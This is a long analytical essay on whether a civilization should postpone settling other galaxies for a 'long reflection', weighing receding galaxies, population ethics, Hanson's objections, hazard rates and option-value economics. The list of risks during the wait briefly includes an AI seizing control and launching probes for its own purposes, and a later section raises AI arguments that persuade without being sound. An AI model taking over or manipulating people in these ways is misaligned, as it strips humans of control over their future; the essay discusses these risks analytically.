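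Results from research at nearby stars could reach Earth within decades or centuries, but they may add little to engine research done in the solar system. On Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, solar collectors made from the planet Mercury would take 31 years to build and supply about ten trillion times as much power as humanity uses today. A shortage of energy would then be unlikely to hold back engine research, though some experiments might still require distant sites. Flight tests certainly would require them, since learning how a probe survives a century in deep space means flying one for that long.

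Light speed also limits how much a civilization can gain by waiting for faster ships. If its ships already travel at a constant fraction F of light speed, reaching light speed itself could make up for a wait of at most roughly (1 − F) × 16.5 billion years. That is about 165 million years at 99% of light speed and under two million at 99.99%. Waiting that long would be justified only if the ships kept getting faster the whole time, and if progress had stopped, speed would be no reason to wait any longer.

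Coasting ships have more to gain from extra speed near the speed of light. In Armstrong and Sandberg's model of the expanding universe, raising the launch speed from 99% to 99.9% of light speed would add about a third to the number of galaxies reached, because the faster craft stays close to light speed for longer. It would also need about three and a half times as much energy per kilogram and have to survive worse collisions. Even at 99% of light speed, a dust grain of about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of an exploding grenade. Better shielding and brakes may be more useful at that stage than stronger launchers. A magnetic sail, for example, could slow the craft without burning fuel by pushing against the magnetic field of the galaxy ahead.

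For a civilization that can use black holes for energy, the starlight wasted during the wait is trivial even compared with the small loss of galaxies. The Sun radiates away about seven parts in 100 million of its mass every million years, and Ord notes that less than 0.1% of the mass of all stars will ever become starlight, whereas matter that spirals into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as light. A civilization limited to starlight would lose more. A star like the Sun shines for about ten billion years, so each year of waiting would waste one ten-billionth of its light. Adding this to the loss of galaxies raises the total annual loss from one part in 5.5 billion to about one part in 3.5 billion. The smallest stars burn for trillions of years, so they would waste a far smaller share of their light each year.

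All these figures assume the standard model of dark energy, in which w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, is exactly −1. If w were below −1, the expansion would speed up so much that it would tear apart galaxies, planets and even atoms within a finite time. Ord observes that a civilization in such a universe might have much less time and could not be so patient. The measurements he relied on put w within about 10% of −1, which does not rule out a value below −1.

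Even where waiting for faster ships is worthwhile, it justifies postponing only the main fleet. A first wave of slow probes would use at most a few hours of the Sun's energy output, and faster probes could still follow and overtake them. A civilization that cared only about how many galaxies it reached could therefore send both. A civilization would need another reason to launch nothing at all, such as the hope of learning what the probes ought to do when they arrive.

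## The proposal to reflect before settling the galaxy

The philosopher William MacAskill proposed the long reflection, a period in which a safe civilization would examine its values before settling other stars. He described it to 80,000 Hours in an interview that the EA Forum's *Long reflection* dates to January 2018. He argues mainly that confident, intelligent people have held terrible moral views throughout history, and that people today probably do too.

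### How long the wait would last

*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces long passages from that interview and a second one from the same year. In the first, MacAskill imagines a civilization that has cut its extinction risk almost to zero and knows far more than ours. Perhaps ten billion people would spend 10,000 years debating what is worth pursuing, and nobody would move to the stars in the meantime. He compares this to thinking before choosing a career. For a civilization that lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is equivalent to seven hours of an 80-year human life. In the second interview he suggests perhaps a million years, which is about a month on the same scale.

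In its *GPI research agenda version 2.1*, the Global Priorities Institute mentions a wait of perhaps tens of thousands of years. It leaves open whether humanity is likely to face a decision that would justify such a wait, and how anyone would organize it. The institute also asks when a planner should leave an irreversible choice to later people, who will know more but may want different things.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord guessed that the reflection would last centuries or more. He divides humanity's future into three phases, in a passage quoted in *What is existential security*. Humanity first reaches existential security, where the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low, then reflects, and then achieves its potential. Ord expects ordinary life and most kinds of progress to continue during the reflection, which he compares to the Renaissance. He would allow more time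 for a decision about other galaxies, since they take millions of years to reach. Commenting on Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), Ord put the ideal length at thousands of years and the upper limit at millions, after which the loss of reachable galaxies would become appreciable. By his estimate of the yearly loss, waiting 10,000 years would put about two millionths of them out of reach.

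Both philosophers want people to use the period of reflection to settle more than moral theory. MacAskill hopes people with different values will find a goal they can all support, or at least a compromise that devotes one part of civilization to art and flourishing and another to pure bliss. Ord adds scientific questions, such as what a civilization can physically achieve and what each route would rule out. He would hold back only radical steps, such as spreading through the galaxy or building superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability). He complains that critics such as the economist Robin Hanson attack a ban on all change, which he says nobody proposed. Even the narrower restraint would need some way to stop a group that wanted to launch early.

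### The argument from past moral error

The case for reflecting first has four premises:

1. Past societies made grave moral errors while feeling sure they were right.
2. Our own society probably makes errors of the same kind.
3. Expansion would copy those errors to other galaxies, where they would be very hard to correct.
4. Careful thought before the launch would reduce them.

Few people would deny that past societies made grave errors. MacAskill's example is Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious but defended slavery because it allowed some people to have good things. *For A Deep Reflection* adds that space settlers who left a few hundred years ago might have taken slavery with them, and those who left sixty years ago might have taken segregation. The cause of such errors is less clear. A commenter on MichaelA's collection thinks Aristotle would probably have changed his mind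 if he had seen modern production lines make the same goods without slaves. If so, better technology would have done more to correct his view than further reflection.

It is reasonable to infer that our own society is also making moral errors, since earlier societies were just as confident in their values. *For A Deep Reflection* names factory farming and the suffering of wild animals as errors that settlers might spread today. But we can't tell from history how large our remaining errors are, and a society that has given up slavery may have fewer left. *No easy eutopia* explains why even a few could matter greatly. The value of a future may depend on many factors multiplied together, so that one low score greatly reduces the total. If there were ten such factors and a civilization scored 80% on each, it would achieve only about 11% of the possible value.

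The claim that expansion would copy our errors is doubtful if taken literally, because settlers who can turn rock into machinery have little use for slaves or farm animals. But they might still bring the attitude behind slavery and animal farming, a disregard for useful beings who cannot object, and apply it to digital minds that work for them. If a settlement did not correct this itself, the victims could expect little help from home.

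The hardest premise to establish is that careful thought reduces moral error. *For A Deep Reflection* argues that anyone who doubts this should want people to think less before big decisions, because our present amount of thought is unlikely to be exactly right. This supports some extra thought but doesn't show how much, since the benefit could run out after ten years or ten thousand. A reader of the essay objects that long chains of reasoning go wrong unless people test them against the world. If each step of an argument has a 95% chance of being sound, a 20-step argument has only a 36% chance. MacAskill's plan partly meets this objection, because AI would create new moral experiences for people to learn from as well as new arguments. But nobody could test a plan for a galaxy at full scale without settling one.

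Ord is confident because moral views improved over the past three thousand years, although very few people had the freedom to think about them. A commenter on Dai's essay credits technology instead, arguing that machines made slavery unnecessary and television made it rewarding for public figures to look kind. The commenter considers most of the improvement fake, citing the treatment of animals, but concedes that long-term vegans generally gain nothing from their choice. Argument must therefore change some people's behavior. But if technology caused most of the improvement, a civilization that held back technology to think might slow its own moral progress.

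### Whether the argument needs moral realism

Neither the argument for reflecting first nor the idea that values can be mistaken depends on moral realism, which *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* defines as the view that there are moral facts independent of human attitudes and practices. *For A Deep Reflection* gives the example of someone who wants to make the universe beautiful. Even if beauty is only a matter of taste, that person has reason to think carefully about how to do it.

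In practice, whether people who reflect well would come to agree matters more than whether moral realism is true. *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* points out that realists and anti-realists can give the same answer to the question about agreement. Both might expect everyone to converge on the same ideals, though only the realist believes those ideals are objectively true. They might also both expect permanent disagreement, with the realist still thinking that one side is right.

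*Moral realism*, a post on the EA Forum, calls full convergence almost certainly false but expects some. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) see obstacles to convergence whether or not moral facts exist. If they exist, the truth may be too alien to motivate anyone. If they don't, people who start from different values are unlikely to end up with the same highly specific ones. A commenter on Dai's essay says that even one person's conclusions could depend on the order in which they read things.

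So the argument doesn't need moral realism, but it supports a weaker conclusion if people's values wouldn't converge on reflection. Each person would still have reason to examine their own values before the launch, but less reason to trust where everyone else's reflection led. People would also have to spend part of the wait bargaining.

### Two theories that rank the same futures oppositely

Population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people, gives the strongest illustration of how bad a wrong choice could be. The total view adds up everyone's welfare, while a critical-level view adds up only how far each person's welfare is above or below some threshold, so adding a life that is worth living but below the threshold makes the outcome worse.

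Suppose the threshold is 2, and settlers could use the same resources to support either a trillion people with a welfare of 1 each or ten billion people with a welfare of 10 each.

| Future | Value on the total view | Value on the critical-level view |
|---|---|---|
| A trillion people at welfare 1 | 1,000 billion | −1,000 billion |
| Ten billion people at welfare 10 | 100 billion | 80 billion |

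Settlers who choose the smaller population lose 90% of the value they could have had if they would have accepted the total view on reflection. If they choose the larger one and would have accepted the critical-level view, the result is worse than an empty universe. *How hard to achieve is eutopia* describes the same reversal and extends it to variable-value views, which, according to *Population Ethics*, resemble the total view for small populations and the average view for large ones. On a variable-value view, the smaller population in this example would be about ten times as valuable, because its average welfare is ten times as high.

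Splitting the resources equally between the two futures does not solve the problem, because the result would be worth 550 billion on the total view but −460 billion on the critical-level view. A supporter of the critical-level view would prefer an empty universe to any split that gave the crowded future more than about 7% of the resources. Dividing the galaxies works well when neither side cares what the other does with its share, but here one side regards the other's ideal as a disaster.

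More thought might help both sides even if neither persuaded the other. Suppose they discovered that the same resources could support 300 billion people at a welfare of 3. That future would be worth 900 billion on the total view and 300 billion on the critical-level view. Supporters of the total view would get 90% of what they wanted, and supporters of the critical-level view would get nearly four times the value they would get from the small population. Reflection is unlikely to produce a theory that everyone finds comfortable, because philosophers have proved that no theory of population ethics can satisfy every one of a set of principles that seem obvious. People would have to decide which of those principles to give up.

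### What would count as settled

Ord's ultimate aim in *The Precipice* is a final answer about the best kind of future for humanity, and he told 80,000 Hours that people should still agree with the answer in a thousand years. Agreement alone is poor evidence of success, since propaganda can also produce it. A better test is whether people keep their views after hearing the strongest objections and learning new facts, though people whose views pass this test could still disagree with each other.

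Stable views can also be wrong. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* imagines someone who spends a century trying to factor a huge number and is then hypnotized into believing that the answer is 2 × 2. That belief might never change. Another commenter replies that a number has the same factors whatever anyone thinks, whereas values may have no correct answer beyond what a person reaches by a process they endorse. But few people would endorse hypnosis, so even on this view a civilization would have to check how its members came to agree.

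A civilization could also agree on a fair procedure without resolving the disagreement. MacAskill suggested dividing the universe among ten billion people, giving each perhaps a thousand galaxies, and letting them trade. On Ord's estimate of about 20 billion reachable galaxies, each person would get two. MacAskill doubted that this was the best process because, if there was a correct moral view, many people might miss it. In their later essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill think partial agreement combined with trade is the most likely way to reach a very good future, but they warn that threats could eliminate the gains. In the population example, supporters of the total view could extract large concessions by threatening to build the crowded worlds that the other side dreads.

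Ord would let people act before the process finishes, but before each bold and possibly irreversible step, he wants them to be confident enough about the broad shape of their goal. He would also require large supermajorities for choices that close off many others, as constitutions often do. By this standard, a civilization might know enough to settle one nearby star long before it knew enough to launch probes at four billion galaxies, provided it could keep the first settlement from launching probes of its own.

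### Viatopia

In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) proposes a broader goal, viatopia, which is a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that future turns out to be. The long reflection is one version of it. He compares such a society to a teenager who doesn't know what career to choose but knows that a good education will keep options open. His provisional list of what the society needs includes wealth, scientific knowledge, very low catastrophic risk, and debates in which better arguments tend to win.

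MacAskill also defines a viatopia more exactly, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. He takes the best feasible outcome to be the one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. A society with a 60% chance of that outcome and a 40% chance of an empty universe would qualify. If the 40% were instead the chance of a future as bad as the best one is good, the society would not qualify, because its expected value would fall to 20% of the best outcome's value.

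The definition doesn't require waiting. A civilization could qualify with its first probes already on their way, or fail to qualify after 10,000 years of debate under a dictator. One commenter noted that MacAskill's list omits the concentration of power, and asked why people who are bad at describing utopia would be better at describing viatopia. The comparison with a teenager is only a partial answer, because we know education helps from seeing many people grow up, and no one has seen a civilization go through this stage.

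### Doing the thinking with AI

MacAskill no longer assumes that the reflection must be long, writing that superintelligence could do so much thinking that the process might take little calendar time. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) expect very rapid technological development even if the computing power used for AI stops growing. *For A Deep Reflection* applies this to moral questions and suggests that people working with AI might make more progress in a few years than humans alone would in 1,000.

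The essay calls this shorter process deep reflection. Jordan Arel, who works on the same idea, uses the term for a state in which a civilization has worked out how to reach a very good future and is also likely to act on that knowledge. The second condition matters because a civilization could find excellent answers and still let the people who control its rockets ignore them. Arel's earlier *Is Optimal Reflection Competitive with Extinction Risk Reduction?* (2025) called this state optimal reflection.

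Cutting the wait from 10,000 years to ten would save almost no galaxies, since even the longer wait loses so few, but it would remove 9,990 years in which a disaster could strike or a rival could launch. To reflect that quickly, the civilization would first have to build superintelligence, accepting early a danger that the longer wait was partly meant to postpone. Ord says he had imagined the reflection coming before superintelligence and thinks MacAskill had too. Ord would rather develop narrower and safer tools, along the lines of theorem provers, and build superintelligence only once people were sure that the risk was low or unavoidable.

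Reflecting first may also take longer than it sounds. In 2018 MacAskill called it reckless to tell an AI to work out what is right and then do it. He wanted AI to offer arguments while people made the judgments, or handed that role to AI very gradually. Under that arrangement, if an AI wrote a thousand years' worth of philosophy in a year, people would still have to read it all before judging it. They could read summaries instead, but then they would have to trust whoever or whatever wrote them.

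Trust is harder to establish in philosophy than in mathematics, where people can check a proof without knowing how anyone found it. Dai, commenting on MacAskill's essay, objects that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and expects AI to make this worse or not help enough. He thinks a solution would need a breakthrough in understanding how philosophy works that is convincing enough for everyone to accept. *For A Deep Reflection* replies to such doubts by comparing Anthropic's Fable with the AI of 2023 and arguing that humans are unlikely to be the best possible decision-makers. But even if AI becomes much better than people at philosophy, people may be unable to tell its good arguments from its merely persuasive ones.

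### Whether time is what people lack

Dai's essay also challenges the long reflection. He believes people are too flawed to use the time well, whereas the name implies that they mainly need more time to think. By his account, people have no workable moral framework, are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, and don't notice how bad they are. Flattery and plausible arguments easily mislead them. He also sees much of their morality as a competition for status that often penalizes careful thought, so they could spend ten thousand years of debate competing for status.

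A commenter questions some of Dai's evidence. Dai cites the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, as a case of people trying to do the most good while overrating their own judgment. The commenter attributes the collapse to fraud and bad incentives, and argues that competence varies a great deal between people. The commenter also thinks the main weakness is a failure to coordinate on a large scale, which Dai mentions only in passing. Any long wait would depend on such coordination.

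Dai wants a long period of correction before anyone builds very powerful AI or reshapes the universe, and he does not conclude that the civilization should launch sooner. He bases his hopes on the progress humans have somehow made over a very long time. Ord replied that he agreed with most of this and saw the correction as part of the long reflection.

Ord and Dai still disagree about the order. Ord would secure civilization against catastrophe first and reflect afterwards. Dai doubts that anyone can be secure while the people in charge still have these flaws, because those people might steer the reflection into a dead end or stop it early out of overconfidence. Ord expects such traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. If Dai is right, a civilization needs a way to tell whether its people have become fit to decide, not just a date for ending the wait, and the people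 who apply that test will have the same flaws.

Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, had raised a related worry in an article on reducing future suffering. In his view, if wise and modest people end up in control, most of the worst futures have already been avoided. He expects most future suffering to come from cases where events become irreversible before such people take charge. A plan to reflect later doesn't help in those cases unless someone acts beforehand to keep the decision open.

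## Hanson's objection and the dangers of waiting

The long reflection assumes that a civilization can hold back long enough to think. Robin Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, doubts that it could and thinks the attempt would do harm. He expects a long reflection to require a world government and thinks it might go on forever. Waiting also exposes a civilization to disasters, which can destroy far more value than is lost when galaxies become unreachable.

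### What the pause would have to forbid

Hanson notes that many people's small choices in the same direction can, within a few decades, produce changes so broad that they would be enormously expensive to reverse. The growth of cities is an example, although nobody chose it as an irreversible step. Hanson argues that stopping such changes for centuries would take global coordination far stronger and more intrusive than preventing nuclear war, asteroid strikes or pandemics. Ord hopes that a bare minimum of binding international rules could keep humanity safe, but even if he is right, such limited rules could not prevent these changes.

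Ord's narrower pause, which delays only radical steps, avoids part of this objection, and Hanson accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time. But culture and technology would keep changing during the pause, so the people who eventually decided what to do with the galaxies might share few values with the people who had agreed to wait.

Even a ban on launches alone would need close policing. Launching the five-kilogram antimatter probe in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan would take less energy than humanity now uses in two days, not counting the energy needed to make the probe's fuel. A civilization with collectors around the Sun could produce that much in less than a millionth of a second, so inspectors could not spot a launch by tracking energy use and would have to watch the launchers instead.

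Slow ships are less of a problem. If a ship left at 1% of light speed and a pursuer followed 100 years later at 50%, the pursuer would catch it about one light-year from home, less than a quarter of the way to the nearest star. A pause could therefore survive some escapes, as long as nobody outside the authority's control could launch at close to light speed.

### An authority strong enough to keep the choice open

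To keep the decision about the galaxies open, a civilization may need an institution powerful enough to make that decision alone. An authority that can stop every launch can also choose who launches first, and anyone who captured it could send out their own probes unopposed. In a passage that Hanson quotes, Ord warns that a single point of control might increase existential risk, through global totalitarianism or by permanently locking in bad values.

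The risk of capture grows with the length of the wait. Suppose the chance of a rogue launch is 1% each year without an authority, and the chance of someone capturing the authority is one in 10,000 each year with one. The annual risk is a hundred times lower with the authority, but the chance of capture over 10,000 years is still about 63%. An institution that is safe enough for a decade may therefore be too dangerous for a long reflection. Dividing the authority's powers would make it harder to capture, but might make it slower to stop a launch.

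The authority would also have to let people argue for launching while preventing them from building a launcher. If it treated the argument as a threat, it would ruin the debate that the pause was meant to protect. Groups that expected harsh treatment would also have a reason to leave before the pause began.

### Whether the pause would end

Hanson expects people to get used to a static world of discussion, and many to come to see it as ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it indefinitely. Stocker (2020) had already raised a similar worry in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, asking why people who could keep up a shared philosophical project for 10,000 years would ever want to stop. One reader of Hanson's post replied that most of human history was static compared with the last few centuries, so people can live with stasis. If that is right,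 a pause would be easier to bear, but people would also be more likely to want it to continue, as Hanson fears.

The rules could reverse the default, so that the pause lapsed unless a large majority voted to renew it. A small group could then no longer prolong the pause, but an impatient minority could end it and force a launch before most people felt ready. Ord's supermajority rule would again let a minority prolong the pause, which is the veto Hanson fears.

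A pause that outlasts its purpose would do little harm by itself. If it had a one-in-a-million chance of ending each year, it would last a million years on average and put only about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies beyond reach. The greater danger is that the civilization is destroyed before the pause ends. If the yearly chance of destruction were also one in a million, the civilization would have only an even chance of surviving to launch.

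### Whether detached discussion finds good values

Stocker also doubts that people could solve moral philosophy "in a vacuum", and *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* explains how people's thinking might get worse. Groups that misunderstand the world do badly in war and trade, and people who follow an argument carefully do better at engineering. Without those pressures, ideas could spread because they were fun to believe or because believers punished doubters. In an economy that had stopped growing, people could gain only if others lost, and they would use moral arguments to fight over resources.

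The essay's evidence is thin. It cites Japan's period of seclusion, which produced no great advance that the author knows of, but Japan's rulers did not close the country so that people could debate ethics. It also claims, based on impression rather than measurement, that universities have become more dogmatic than businesses. The argument about incentives is more persuasive. MacAskill hopes migration will provide a check, because where people choose to live is some evidence of which societies are better. The essay objects that he also suggests limiting countries' populations, which could close the most attractive societies to newcomers.

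A reader of the essay adds that many people become dedicated altruists because the world is in a desperate state. People who grew up during a safe and comfortable pause might form different values, and it is hard to say whether these values would be better or worse.

Most of this applies to a pause that stops economic growth, and the essay concedes that supporters may not want one. A civilization confined to the solar system would still have room to grow. At 2% growth a year, its energy use would take about 1,500 years to reach ten trillion times today's level, roughly what Armstrong and Sandberg's solar collectors could supply. Settling other galaxies would not sustain that rate for long either, because the volume that ships can reach grows at most with the cube of time, which is soon slower than 2% a year.

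### Whether present values should steer the future

Part of the dispute is whether people today should try to steer the distant future at all. Some readers of Hanson's post pointed to his book about an economy of emulated human brains, which they thought would contain very little of what people now value. He answered that he does have values, and that such a world would probably contain more of what he values than today's does. He would prefer that world, even without constraints, to endless reflection, and he was not confident that constraints chosen after a long reflection would improve it.

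Someone who agrees with Hanson about this has little to gain from waiting, because the wait is meant to prevent a future that its founders would reject on reflection. But if someone sees his world of emulated brains as a disaster, they could accept everything he says about the dangers of a pause and still want one. One reader took roughly that position, preferring even endless reflection to extinction or to values reshaped by economic pressure.

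### How the risk builds up

A waiting civilization can lose everything in at least four ways:

- **Extinction.** A war, an accident or a natural disaster kills everyone before the launch.
- **Takeover.** A group or an AI seizes control, then ends the discussion or sends out probes for its own purposes.
- **Permanent stagnation.** The civilization survives but never launches.
- **Value drift.** Its aims change gradually in ways its founders did not choose or would not endorse, and it settles the galaxies for purposes they would have hated.

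The hazard rate is the chance per year that a waiting civilization suffers an existential catastrophe. If the rate is h, the chance of surviving T years is (1 − h)^T, or about e^(−hT). At one in a million per year, a civilization has about a 1% chance of losing everything in 10,000 years. That expected loss is about 5,500 times the loss from receding galaxies over the same period. The loss from receding galaxies would be larger only if the hazard rate were below one in 5.5 billion per year.

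| Source of loss | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard of 1 in 10,000 per year | 9.5% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| Hazard of 1 in a million per year | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |
| Hazard of 1 in 100 million per year | 0.001% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Receding galaxies | 0.00002% | 0.0002% | 0.02% |

The highest rate in the table is about 1% per century. In a comment on Jordan Stone's *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), Ord guesses that humanity could reach that level within a few centuries without great difficulty. But a civilization that stopped there and began a 10,000-year reflection would probably not survive to finish it. MacAskill's condition that the risk should first fall almost to zero is therefore very demanding. To keep the loss over 10,000 years below 0.1%, the annual risk would have to be under one in ten million.

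The rate need not stay constant. Ord points out that indefinite survival requires the risk per century to keep falling by some fixed fraction. If it started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, the total risk would be just under 10%, however long the wait lasted. Value drift doesn't fit this calculation well, since it doesn't happen on a single date and can also improve a civilization's aims.

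As in Bostrom's comparison, safety matters far more than speed. Halving an annual risk of one in a million would save about 0.5% of the expected value over a 10,000-year wait, as much as the universe's expansion removes in 27 million years. Nautilus' *Why Colonizing the Galaxy Is the Highest Good* favours settlement but similarly concludes that keeping civilization intact matters more today than preparing to leave.

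These losses count against waiting only if an earlier launch would have prevented them. Suppose the hazard rate is one in a million a year before the launch and half that afterwards. Waiting 10,000 years then adds about 0.5% to the risk, not 1%. If launching raised the hazard, waiting would be safer.

### Whether expansion lowers the hazard

Spreading out protects a civilization against disasters that strike one place. Ord compares a civilization with many settlements to a species, which can long outlive any of its members. Even a few settlements greatly reduce the risk of losing the whole civilization if their disasters are independent and the survivors rebuild the settlements that are destroyed. If each settlement had a 10% chance of being destroyed in any century, adding two settlements each time the civilization's age grew tenfold would be enough to give it a chance of lasting for ever.

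Stone argues that other catastrophes could spread across a whole galaxy, so every new settlement is another place one could start. His candidates include self-replicating weapons and a hypothetical form of matter that converts ordinary matter on contact. Ord agreed that this creates a tension he had not noticed. In a galaxy with 100 billion settled systems, each century would carry as much of this risk as a single system faces in 100 billion centuries. He thinks the number of independently governed systems matters more than the number of people, because a well-governed system can stop its most reckless citizens from causing a catastrophe.

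Ord illustrated the tension with a simple model in which, each century, every planet has a 10% chance of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying all the others too.

| Planets settled | Chance that all destroy themselves in one century | Chance that one destroys them all | Total risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.0001% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.0002% | 1% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.0006% | 0.0007% |
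| 1,000 | almost zero | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | almost zero | 63% | 63% |

In the model, total risk is lowest with about six planets, at about 0.07% over 10,000 years. Ord chose the model's inputs arbitrarily, but the same pattern appears whenever local disasters are common and galaxy-wide ones are rare. A civilization that wanted only to survive the wait would settle a few places and then stop.

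Whether any catastrophe could spread this way is uncertain. The most extreme candidate is vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, just as a ball can rest in a dip partway down a hill. If someone pushed a small region out of its current state, the lower state would spread at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. In the survey *Vacuum Decay*, 20 physicists gave an average probability of 46% that our vacuum is not in its lowest state. If it isn't, they put the chance that arbitrarily advanced technology could trigger the decay at 19% on average. Their answers to this second question were sharply split, with 11 answering zero and five answering 90% or more.

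*Destroying the universe* (2026) estimates a 25% chance that an advanced civilization could destroy the universe, but considers it very unlikely that one could do so using only the resources of the solar system. One possible route would need a particle accelerator somewhat shorter than the radius of the Milky Way if built with existing methods. If that is right, expanding into space creates a danger that waiting at home avoids.

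Stone concludes that if such catastrophes are possible, one is almost certain to happen eventually, because small chances add up across many settlements and long periods. But if there is only a 25% chance that physics allows anyone to trigger vacuum decay, no number of settlements can raise the risk from it above 25%. Lukas Finnveden, replying to Stone, also thinks that defenders would probably have the advantage in space. An attacker has to concentrate energy on a tiny target from far away, and the target can dodge unpredictably. Distance and dodging would help against lasers and projectiles but not against vacuum decay.

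Stone would ban interstellar travel until people have solved these problems. Delay alone only postpones the danger, because settlements founded 10,000 years later would run the same risks unless someone had found a safeguard by then. Ord suggests sending machines without people, or housing people in virtual worlds where they cannot affect anything outside. Either safeguard would have to be designed before launch, which justifies waiting only until a good design exists.

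Speed also gives some protection against vacuum decay. *Destroying the universe* calculates that galaxies near the frontier could survive if settlers travelled close enough to the speed of light, because a wave of destruction that started behind the settlers would never catch up. Slower settlers would lose almost everything. A civilization that could not rule out vacuum decay would therefore have an extra reason to wait for faster ships.

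### Settlements within the solar system

A civilization could get much of the protection without leaving the solar system, by building settlements that could survive if Earth did not. Doing so would not put any galaxies out of reach or commit anyone to a plan for them. *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* cites an estimate that a Mars colony able to feed a million people would take at least a century to build, or 1% of a 10,000-year wait. Messages between Earth and Mars take minutes, so people on each planet could inspect the other and respond quickly to trouble.

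Such settlements would protect against an asteroid strike, a pandemic or a nuclear war on Earth. They would do much less against a hostile AI or a dictator with spacecraft, either of which could reach Mars within months. If disasters confined to one planet made up half of a one-in-a-million annual risk, settlements that removed that half entirely would cut the loss over 10,000 years from 1% to 0.5%. That is still more than 2,500 times the loss from receding galaxies. Stone doubts that even planetary disasters are a strong reason to hurry, because almost none would leave Earth less habitable than Mars. If so, shelters on Earth might protect against some of the same dangers sooner.

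The settlements could also weaken the pause. In the discussion of his essay, Stone recalls an argument by the political scientist Daniel Deudney that a self-sustaining Mars colony would make expansion into space irreversible, because its culture would diverge from Earth's and Earth could no longer control it. Each independent settlement would also be another possible launch site and another party to any agreement. Earth would have the most influence over the terms while the colony still depended on it for food and spare parts, so the time to agree on inspections and a launch ban would be during that first century.

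## The economics of irreversible investment applied to launching

Settlements inside the solar system leave the larger decision open. Economists have a method for calculating the option value of such a decision, which is the extra expected value of keeping an irreversible choice open while learning more. They developed the idea for dams, roads and factories. Applied to a launch, it gives a break-even point between the losses from delay and the losses from mistaken values.

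### From canyons to factories

*The Economics of Environmental Preservation* (1972) considers whether to dam Hells Canyon on the Snake River or leave it wild. People can put off the dam and still build it later, but once they build it, they can't get the canyon back if they regret the choice.

Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) built a theory on that asymmetry. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages take irreversible steps too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

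Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the model in two periods. A planner can develop a piece of land now or decide later, when the future benefits are known. Let D be the later benefit of having developed the land and P the later benefit of having preserved it. A planner who develops now gets D, whatever it turns out to be. A planner who waits gets the larger of D and P. A planner who waits but chooses by today's averages, without using what the wait reveals, gets only the option with the better average. Writing E for the expected value, the option value is

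E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P]).

The value of being able to choose after seeing the results is never negative, because choosing then can't be worse on average than choosing before. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, used average results anyway.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the same idea for business in their book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), and Fisher shows that their option value is mathematically identical. Pindyck's earlier paper *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) gives a simple example. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 today, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal odds. At 10% interest, building now brings an expected profit of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises brings an expected $386 in today's money.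 The firm should wait even though building now has a positive expected value, because waiting lets it avoid building a factory that would lose money if the price falls.

The result depends on the cost of waiting. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because the sales lost in the first year would outweigh the benefit of seeing the new price. It should also build now if it could not build later. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the general rule that a firm should invest only when waiting would cost more than the information is worth.

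Pindyck also treats a project whose value fluctuates at random forever. With interest at 4%, a delay cost of 4% a year and typical yearly swings of 20%, his formula implies that the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. Doubling the delay cost lowers that threshold to about 1.4 times. If delay cost nothing, the firm would never invest, because there would always be more to learn. A civilization that loses one part in 5.5 billion of its galaxies a year is close to that limit. But questions about values, unlike prices, might eventually be settled, which would remove the reason to wait.

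### A launch in two periods

These economists were writing about land and factories. The following example applies their reasoning to a launch, with invented numbers.

A civilization is unsure which of two equally likely sets of values is right. A launch under the right set is worth 100, and a launch under the wrong set is worth 10, so launching now is worth 55 on average. If the civilization waits, it has a 60% chance of discovering which set is right, and otherwise it launches knowing no more than before. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 55 = 82 before counting any risk, which gives an option value of 82 − 55 = 27.

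While it waits, the civilization could also lose everything to a disaster that it would have survived had it launched earlier. If the chance of such a loss is r, waiting is worth 82 × (1 − r), which exceeds 55 as long as r is below about 33%. If r is 1%, waiting is still better as long as the chance of learning is above about 1.2%.

The numbers change a great deal if mistaken values do less damage. In this table, the third column assumes a 60% chance of learning.

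| Value of a launch under the wrong values | Value of launching now | Highest risk at which waiting pays | Chance of learning needed if the risk is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 33% | 1.2% |
| 50 | 75 | 17% | 3% |
| 90 | 95 | 3% | 19% |
| 98 | 99 | 0.6% | 100% |

The first row suits people who agree with *The most important thing we'll ever do*, which argues that a civilization must get every important moral question right or lose nearly all the value. Someone who expects most decent futures to be almost equally good would use the last two rows, where even a small danger can justify launching now.

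The loss of galaxies hardly affects the result. In the first row, if it were the only downside of a 10,000-year wait, a one-in-450,000 chance of learning would justify waiting. A million-year wait would require a chance of about one in 4,500. This fits Bostrom's ranking of safety above speed, but his comparison leaves out how likely a civilization is to use its time well.

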